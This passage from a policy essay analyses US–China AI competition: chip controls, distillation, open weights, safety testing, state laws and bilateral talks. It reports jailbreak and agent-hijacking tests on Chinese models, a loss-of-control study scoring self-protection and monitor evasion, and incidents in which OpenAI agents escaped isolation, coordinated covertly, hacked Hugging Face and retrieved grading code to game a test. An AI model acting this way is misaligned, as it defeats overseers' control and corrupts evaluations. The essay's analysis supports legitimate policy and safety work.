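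Critics doubted that these numbers could explain much, especially for DeepSeek, whose share was under 1% of the total. The amount of data partly supports them. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Moonshot collected about 7 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. Copied answers on that scale can't replace pretraining, but the later stages of training use far less data, and a few billion tokens of good reasoning could help a great deal there. Anthropic could count the exchanges but couldn't see how the companies used them. It also sells the product being copied and wants the US government to act, so its account needs outside confirmation. Its May paper cited one piece of outside confirmation, an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese developers depend.

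Anthropic also argued that tighter chip controls would make distillation harder, because a company still needs a minimum amount of compute to train on what it copies. That is true, but the minimum is much less than the company would need to work everything out alone. More important for safety, distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so an imitator can follow the leader closely but will struggle to pass it.

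### Open weights

Chip controls also do less to limit a model's use once its developer publishes the weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the compute to serve them. But the company planned to publish the weights within days, after which anyone with enough chips, in any country, could run K3 without using Moonshot's chips.

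A developer cannot take back model weights once it has published them. The AI Security Institute points out that people can copy the weights, run them where nobody is watching and remove the developer's safeguards. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, believed governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

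If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the risk of losing control no longer depends only on how many organisations can train one. Thousands more could run it, modify it and give it tools and goals. They would need far more compute to train its successor, so export controls would still slow that step. American developers can create the same problem. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026, and chip export controls do not affect an American company's decision to do so.

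### What a lead of this size can pay for

Amodei's buffer argument in his ChinaTalk interview assumed a two-year lead, six months of which would go to safety. If American companies stopped for six months, they would end up three months behind by Raschka's measurement, two months behind by Epoch AI's average, level or a month ahead by Barry's cyber figure, and two months ahead by CAISI's eight-month figure. None of these results leaves the margin that Amodei's reasoning requires, since he expects each country to race when the other is close.

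Chinese companies would also slow down if they could no longer learn from American models. In Gan's model, a follower that gets four fifths of its progress from the leader needs twice as long as the lead to catch a leader who has halted. A three-month lead would then last exactly six months, with no margin, while a seven-month lead would last 14 months and the plan would work. This result depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones, so the doubts about distillation apply here as well.

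Defenders of the controls reply that the lead would be even smaller without them, and they are probably right. China seems to own a little under half the AI chips it would have bought in an open market. By the rule above, that shortage would set Chinese companies back about seven months, which is the whole measured lag. The rule therefore implies that without the controls, Chinese companies would be level with American ones or even ahead. That is hard to believe, because American companies also have far more money, so the rule must overstate the effect. But the controls have plausibly added a few months to the lead, and Chinese executives' complaints about chips support this.

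The same rule suggests that stricter enforcement could add about four months to the delay. Without smuggled chips, China would have less than a third of the chips it would own if there were no export controls, which corresponds to a delay of about 11 months. Its lag of three to eight months would then grow to between seven and 12, at best the low end of the 12–24 months that Anthropic hoped for. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), written after Washington had restricted chip rental, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A six-month pause would reduce a nine-month lead to three months.

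More modest precautions require a smaller lead. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026, and its partners used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later with a similar ability to build cyberattacks (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). This lead of a few months gave defenders a head start against misuse, but Anthropic kept building stronger models in the meantime.

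## How careful developers on each side have been

Holding Chinese developers back reduces the risk much more if they are less careful than American ones. The buffer argument also depends on American developers using part of their lead to work on safety. By December 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on both points, though much of it concerns misuse of AI rather than loss of control.

### How readily Chinese models help with harm

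Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers use prompts called jailbreaks to try to get around the refusals. Within two weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it. According to Fortune (2025), R1 blocked none of them, whereas OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26%.

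The US government published a larger comparison that September, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

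The testers also ran the models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and gave them malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as those built on the American models. In simulation, some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so his department clearly wanted to make a point, but the results agree with the Cisco test. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the test didn't include any filters on DeepSeek's own service. That is a fair test of a model that anyone can download, though not of what users of DeepSeek's app would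 see.

Later Chinese models did somewhat better. When CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build attacks on real software flaws, with no stated bad purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

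The other results from 2026 are worse for the Chinese companies, though each has a weakness. Anthropic cites an independent assessment, published in April, that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American models did. Anthropic gives no figures. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the test can't show which country's models refuse more.

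In September, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, and presumably knows Claude's defences better than anyone.

Together, the tests show fairly clearly that Chinese models have been easier to misuse than American ones. They understate how easily open-weight models from either country can be misused, because CAISI tried only prompts, and a person who downloads the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

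### Precautions against losing control

These tests don't measure the precautions needed to prevent a loss of control. Developers can isolate agents during tests, record everything the agents do, check whether a model deceives its testers, and decide in advance which results would make them stop. A model could refuse every question about nerve gas and still work against its developer on a long task. Even the hijacked DeepSeek agents were following a human attacker's orders.

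Weak refusals may still suggest wider carelessness. Training a model to refuse is one of the easier safety measures, and a company that neglects it has probably not done the harder work either. But American companies also train models to refuse because their corporate customers don't want an embarrassing chatbot, so good refusals are only modest evidence that a company is careful about keeping control of its AI.

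Published safety work is another rough guide to how careful developers have been. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Some of the other ten may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders cannot check. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), only twelve companies worldwide had published frontier safety policies, which describe how they will handle the most serious risks, by December 2025.

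Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared ten Chinese models with three American ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored each model on three traits: its tendency to pursue aims that people did not intend, such as protecting itself, its ability to do serious harm, and its ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they think a system is dangerous only when it has all three traits. A model that scored 0.5 on each would get 0.125 overall.

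The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 and did not simply rise with ability. Huang and colleagues highlight that Gemini 3 Pro was much more prone to failure than GPT-5.2, though both are American models of similar ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising when it was being observed but seldom acted on it.

The researchers tested their method by running the models through 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only when a model achieved a harmful aim and a second AI, acting as monitor, missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. The team then retrained one of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, on its weaknesses and told the monitor what to look for. The model's failure rate fell from 32% to 22%.

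These results show no clear split by country, which counts against the idea that the danger of losing control lies mainly with Chinese developers. But the test is flawed because some of the simulated cases included instructions to misbehave. In one, the model's standing instructions were to hide a copy of malicious code before deleting the original. A model that failed such a case was partly following a bad instruction, which is again close to misuse. The scores also cover only finished models, so they are little help in judging how a company handles a dangerous system before release.

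### Chinese promises, rules and delays

Chinese companies have made promises much like the American ones. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others in promising to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep within those limits. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments.

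China has had binding AI rules for longer than the United States, but they mostly address risks other than loss of control. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion have had to carry out a security assessment, and political content is a main concern. The rules do not cover models used only inside a company, where AI systems would do AI research.

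Newer Chinese guidance covers loss of control, though it does not bind companies. Huang and colleagues list China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, alongside the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as policies that address the risk. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, have written a risk framework for developers. Its second version sets "red lines", meaning outcomes that no developer should accept, for loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the laboratory's tests of leading models in seven areas of risk.

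Concordia AI's newest guidance, written with Zhipu, is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It advises developers to sort models into green, yellow and red zones. They can publish green models, should release yellow ones in stages or to selected users, and should hold back red ones. It also advises them to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because they can't take back published weights.

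They deliberately leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That reasoning is weak, because they write in the same document that a developer cannot monitor or retract a model once people have downloaded it. If such a model began to act against human intentions, its developer could not correct or stop it.

Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter precautions for models well below the frontier. This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal gains little from a model that is no better than what is already available. But a developer would have fewer duties the further behind it is, so if chip controls hold Chinese developers back, they would be expected to take less care with each release, although each release would also be less dangerous.

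Zhipu had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it had trained the model specifically to find software flaws and at first let only selected security partners use it. It published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for lasting access to their most capable hacking models.

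According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that Zhipu (Z.ai) was, to his knowledge, the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Zhipu added protections by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. But a company can screen and monitor only on its own servers, so despite two weeks of preparation, anyone who downloaded the weights got only the refusal training.

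Moonshot took a different precaution that autumn by reducing K3.1 Pro's ability to write attacks before release. Chinese developers therefore seem to have become more careful during 2026, as their models came close to the frontier. This is similar to the result in the race models, where teams that are far behind take the fewest precautions. But the evidence comes from only two companies, and a stronger model also gives its developer more to be careful about.

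### What American developers did while ahead

The best-documented case of AI agents escaping their developer's control happened at an American company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

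Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a further episode on 19 July, in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state sued in November, alleging that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack because its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems, according to a December Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

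These incidents do not prove that American companies are more careless than Chinese ones. The companies with the most capable agents have the most opportunities for this kind of accident, and a similar event in China might never become public. But OpenAI was months ahead of every Chinese developer and still had not managed to isolate its agents from each other, a basic precaution.

Three weeks later OpenAI did slow down. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required stronger safeguards at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security requirements and planned to develop Astra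 more slowly until the safeguards were ready. Paganini's *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* (2026) calls this the first time an AI company had publicly slowed a model's development over cybersecurity.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model was available by 9 November, when Anthropic published Astra's scores next to those of Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI therefore held Astra back for between three and a half weeks and about three months after its first warning.

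OpenAI's delay is the best example of a leading developer spending time on safety, and some of the measures are relevant to loss of control. In a statement on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, OpenAI said that it now monitors all its agents for risky actions and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. It also described isolated test environments, which the July agents had lacked in practice. But OpenAI gave cyber risk as the reason for the delay, and its own rules would have required the safeguards regardless of its lead over China.

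Anthropic came closer to citing its lead as a reason for caution when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, because it expected other companies to build similar models soon. That decision applied the buffer argument to repairing other people's software before criminals could attack it. Neither company has paused improvements to its models for six months, or for any other fixed period, to learn how to control them.

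In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its policy by dropping its unilateral commitments, including one to pause if its safeguards were not ready for a more capable model. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei gave a general reason for revising such policies, writing that fixed lists of requirements tend to use up most of a company's compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, while bigger risks go unforeseen. This is a fair argument against detailed lists of tests, but a much weaker one against promising to pause when safeguards are missing.

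The commitment was hard to keep because Anthropic would have been pausing alone. Chip controls on China do little to change that, because CAISI put the best Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier that April, while OpenAI and Google were much closer. Anthropic's policy was also voluntary, like those of other developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some companies promise in such policies to delete a dangerous model's weights, while others promise only to pause.

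On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. Those who signed included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. That number does not settle whether Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, but the company that argued most fully for using a lead to be careful did withdraw its own promise to stop in February.

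### Can one law bind every American company?

In 2025 Amodei proposed dealing with rivalry among American companies through a single law that binds them all. Three states have since passed laws that apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta alike.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
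| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A law can bind rivals who don't trust each other, as Amodei said, but these laws mostly require companies to describe what they do, and each company writes its own framework. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its pause commitments.

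The penalties are small too. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, but the audits don't start until 2028. The AI Futures Project expects that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human researchers, so by its forecast the audits would start after the most dangerous period had begun.

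The federal government has no such law, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for companies to give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement. Yet the Commerce Department's ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept both models withdrawn from 12 June to 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

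This is better evidence for Amodei's claim than the state laws, because Washington made a leading company withdraw its best models. But officials did so over misuse by foreigners. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that they were still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Companies can't plan their safety work around standards they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats rivals equally.

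Amodei's June 2026 proposal, under which the government could block a model that failed its tests, would go much further. Anthropic then circulated a weaker bill in Congress. Under the draft that Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, whereas Amodei's essay had called for the government to run the evaluations itself or to authorise and inspect the evaluators.

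The draft would also have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and it would rewrite it. A court would probably struggle with the test for loss of control in particular, because a developer can rarely show that a model is about to escape until it has started to.

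### Fear of China and American rules

Amodei's reply also depends on politicians being willing to pass such a law, and he expected them to refuse if China were level with the US. People did use fear of China to argue against regulation, as Altman did before the Senate in 2025. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear which side they would help.

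Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, saying that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. A legislator who believes him has less reason to worry that a safety test would hand China the lead, and chip controls could reduce that worry further.

The order of events fits this theory badly. By most public measures, the American lead was longer in 2024 than it has been since, and DeepSeek's best model was almost ten months behind at the end of that year. Yet in September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. By Amodei's own argument, his company gained most from strict rules, but he had mixed feelings about the bill because he feared it would put the wrong requirements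 into law. California passed SB 53 a year later, after R1 had narrowed the gap, and New York and Illinois followed.

Fear of China may have made the later laws weaker, since SB 53 requires disclosure, while SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down. But in June 2026 Amodei wrote that policymakers had become unusually open to action because they could now see AI's risks and economic power, and because the public had turned against leaving it unregulated. He did not list the length of the American lead as a reason.

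## What happened to US–China cooperation on AI safety

Chip controls could increase the risk of losing control of AI if they discourage China from cooperating to reduce it. Critics of the controls expect this to happen, while defenders argue that Beijing will take AI safety talks seriously only once it is far behind. American and Chinese officials have met several times since 2024 to discuss AI, and those meetings are the best, but limited, evidence on who is right.

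### Two predictions about Beijing

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, makes the critics' case from the Chinese side. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that experts from both countries already discuss most of the technical questions, so the main obstacles to official talks are political. She asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Distrust also makes accidents more dangerous. If an AI system malfunctions and attacks a foreign network, a government that expects hostility may think the attack was deliberate and retaliate before anyone knows what happened.

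Cai Cuihong of Fudan University calls the rivalry a paradox, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She says that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. She also says that China will not let Washington bring it under safety rules that the United States has written alone.

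Chinese scholars have reasons to oppose American export controls regardless of how the controls affect safety. But Xiao also criticises Beijing, saying it keeps asking for substantive technical talks without publishing a clear agenda for them.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy in the Biden White House, makes the fullest case for defenders of the controls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology and will not accept limits while it thinks it can catch up. He wants Washington to hold narrow safety talks while closing every loophole in the controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Facing a longer lead, he argues, China would gain from any deal that put even modest limits on American AI, and it would keep its promises for fear that the US would use its superior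 models to detect cheating.

McGuire's evidence comes mostly from arms control. China has long refused to negotiate serious limits on its weapons. Its military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that concessions to Washington helped to bring down the Soviet Union. These beliefs explain why China resists a deal now, but they are also a problem for McGuire's remedy, because strategists who hold them would presumably be most suspicious of a treaty offered by a rival two years ahead.

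McGuire also points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later, the two countries signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. But the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union both before and after the crisis, so it was fear that changed the negotiations, rather than the American lead. McGuire reasonably doesn't want to wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, but his example gives little reason to think that a lead in AI would have the same effect.

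### Geneva and the two years without talks

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, 19 months after the first chip rule. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

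McGuire recalls that the Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says they wanted the controls lifted, and that Washington rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, gives a more positive Chinese account in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He doesn't mention chips, and writes that the meeting covered AI risks and global governance and was a cautious but meaningful step.

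If the American accounts are right, critics can say that the controls pushed safety off the agenda. Defenders can reply that Beijing showed how badly it wanted the controls eased, which the case for using them as bargaining leverage depends on. But Washington didn't say what it wanted in return for easing them, so nobody learned what China would have conceded.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Each government would have kept humans in charge whatever the other did, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and form of the announcement. Within three weeks, the United States announced new export controls on memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

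A commentary in Townhall (2026), an American conservative site, argued that Geneva "produced nothing because there was no leverage", and that there is leverage now. The first claim is too strong, because the nuclear statement followed from the Geneva talks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The second is doubtful because the American lead has shrunk since 2024, so if a lead produces leverage, Geneva should have gone better than later talks.

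The two governments then held no official talks on AI risks for two years. The tighter controls could have caused this, but the United States also changed presidents in January 2025 and fought a trade war with China that spring.

Tsinghua's center and the Brookings Institution continued their unofficial expert talks, which began in 2019 and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026. At the thirteenth, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants discussed how to rank AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). After three years of chip controls, Chinese and American experts were still working on the risk of losing control of AI, though they could not commit their governments to anything.

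### Three summits in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview seems to have restarted the official talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains why in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Chinese officials at first suspected that the model's hacking ability was hype, or an excuse to shut China out. Later they worried that American companies would build such systems, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Anthropic had not included any Chinese institution among the partners who could use Mythos to repair their software, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

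This is the best evidence for defenders of export controls. Beijing apparently became more willing to talk because an American model had an ability that China lacked. But the American lead was a matter of months in a single skill, and nobody knows how much of it came from chip controls. Beijing also wanted protection from the American model, which is different from wanting limits on its own models.

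President Trump met Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths (metals that many electronic parts need), and mentions neither AI nor chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists, which would address misuse.

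The summit also created two boards, one for trade and one for investment. According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, they leave advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls "outside the room".

Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks. In late July officials were still planning them for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Relations had worsened by then. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, and Bessent had suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies over claims that they had copied American models. China's Commerce Ministry called such proposals a double standard. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor.

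In a speech in Shanghai that July, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" and criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, which listeners took as a reference to American chip controls, according to Quartz (2026).

When Xi visited Washington in late September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but had not yet signed it. The White House said the two countries had set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and would hold the "next exchange" by November (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The word "next" suggests that the planned September talks had happened in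 some form. The reported results included tariffs, coal and rare earths, but nothing on chips.

The incident channel is the only official result that bears directly on loss of control. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington would have needed a quick and believable way to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which the channel might provide. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the agents, so one country's tools may be useful in the other's accident. But a channel only helps after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't limit what anyone builds.

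The presidents met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department restricted chip rentals abroad by Chinese companies. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he spoke first of "any military decisions" that AI makes and then only of "major" military operations. The second version, unlike the first, would allow an army to let AI choose small targets on its own.

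Bessent said that the H200 was still the best processor China could buy, that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, and that Washington had cut back remote access. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again asked for human control.

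| Meeting | Result on AI | Form it took | Chips at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None announced | Talks between officials | China asked for relief and the US refused |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Matching statements by the two presidents | US tightened controls within three weeks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Promise of official AI talks | Announced by Bessent and the Chinese Foreign Ministry | H200 sales approved, but Beijing was holding them up |
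| Washington, September 2026 | Incident channel and regular dialogue | Separate statements by the two governments | No result announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | Described by Bessent on television | US restricted chip rental three days earlier |

According to these accounts, no one signed an agreement on AI at any of the five meetings, and none of the results requires a developer in either country to test a model, delay it or refrain from building it.

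### What the meetings can show

China attended the Geneva talks and agreed to new ones while the controls were in force, so the strongest version of the critics' claim, that Beijing will not discuss AI safety while the controls last, is wrong. Xi also met Trump warmly in Shenzhen days after a new restriction, the timing Xiao had warned against. But a meeting between presidents is a poor test of her warning. Any harm from a restriction will show in the technical talks, where experts may arrive with less to say or without permission to say it.

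The defenders' strongest claim is no better supported. After four years of controls, the results are still statements that require little of either government. McGuire can answer that Washington has never applied maximum pressure, and the loopholes were certainly large. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that he supported the controls in January 2023 because they might plausibly keep China from frontier AI and give the US a big lead. He has since argued that they failed.

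Too much changed at once to rule out weaker versions of either claim. Beijing agreed to new AI talks five months after Trump allowed H200 sales, which fits the critics' claim, and five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, which fits the defenders'. The H200 decision is the less likely cause, because Beijing probably wouldn't have agreed to talks in exchange for chips it was keeping out. Lee says the earlier openings for H200 sales failed because Beijing slowed the purchases for fear of depending on American technology.

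The wider truce is a better candidate. At Busan in South Korea in October 2025, Trump and Xi pledged that neither side would take steps that the other saw as a major escalation. According to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum, the pledge mainly concerned American controls on semiconductors and Chinese controls on rare earths. Washington has therefore already bargained with export controls, but to obtain minerals. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The suspension of the rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies ends the same day. Washington appears to be holding that rule in reserve for the trade negotiations, and a concession made there can't be offered again in exchange for cooperation on AI safety.

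Both presidents also had reasons to improve relations that had nothing to do with AI. Trump wanted help with Iran and farm and aircraft sales before the November midterm elections, while Xi wanted lower tariffs and a smooth summit as host in Shenzhen. Nobody can know whether China would have cooperated more over the last four years without chip controls. It might instead have raised a different complaint in Geneva.

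### Why Washington never offered the trade

In 2024, China apparently wanted to discuss trading safety measures for chips. But the American specialists McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chips out of the safety talks, though they disagree about how tight export controls should be.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that making AI safe is a hard and changing problem, and that a government which works on it only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. He would walk away from talks if Chinese officials came only to trade safety promises for chips. He is probably right about research, but his argument applies much less to a limit on the size of training runs. A country can obey such a limit while resenting it, provided that others can check that it complies.

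Sheehan proposes that the two countries pursue "AI safety in parallel", each acting for its own reasons while telling the other what it is doing. This would directly reduce the pressure to race, since governments that know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume that it takes none. He would also share some methods. He thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to have a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Singer would start with methods for testing models, and notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks gave results that Jack Clark of Anthropic found similar to his own company's.

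This plan requires little of either government, so it could continue despite considerable hostility over chips. But it would lack the benefit claimed in the bargaining argument, that each country would slow down because the other had agreed to.

MacCarthy and Schonander also warn supporters of controls that Washington should not use the safety talks to press China to restrict its open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as a second attempt to hold back its industry. They consider it a mistake to offer China chips in exchange for such restrictions.

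Beijing's behaviour has also made the trade less attractive. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that Chinese companies were smuggling in billions of dollars' worth of chips "despite restrictions from both the American and Chinese sides". The companies want the chips, but the government would have to sign an agreement.

### Could chips show whether a country is cheating?

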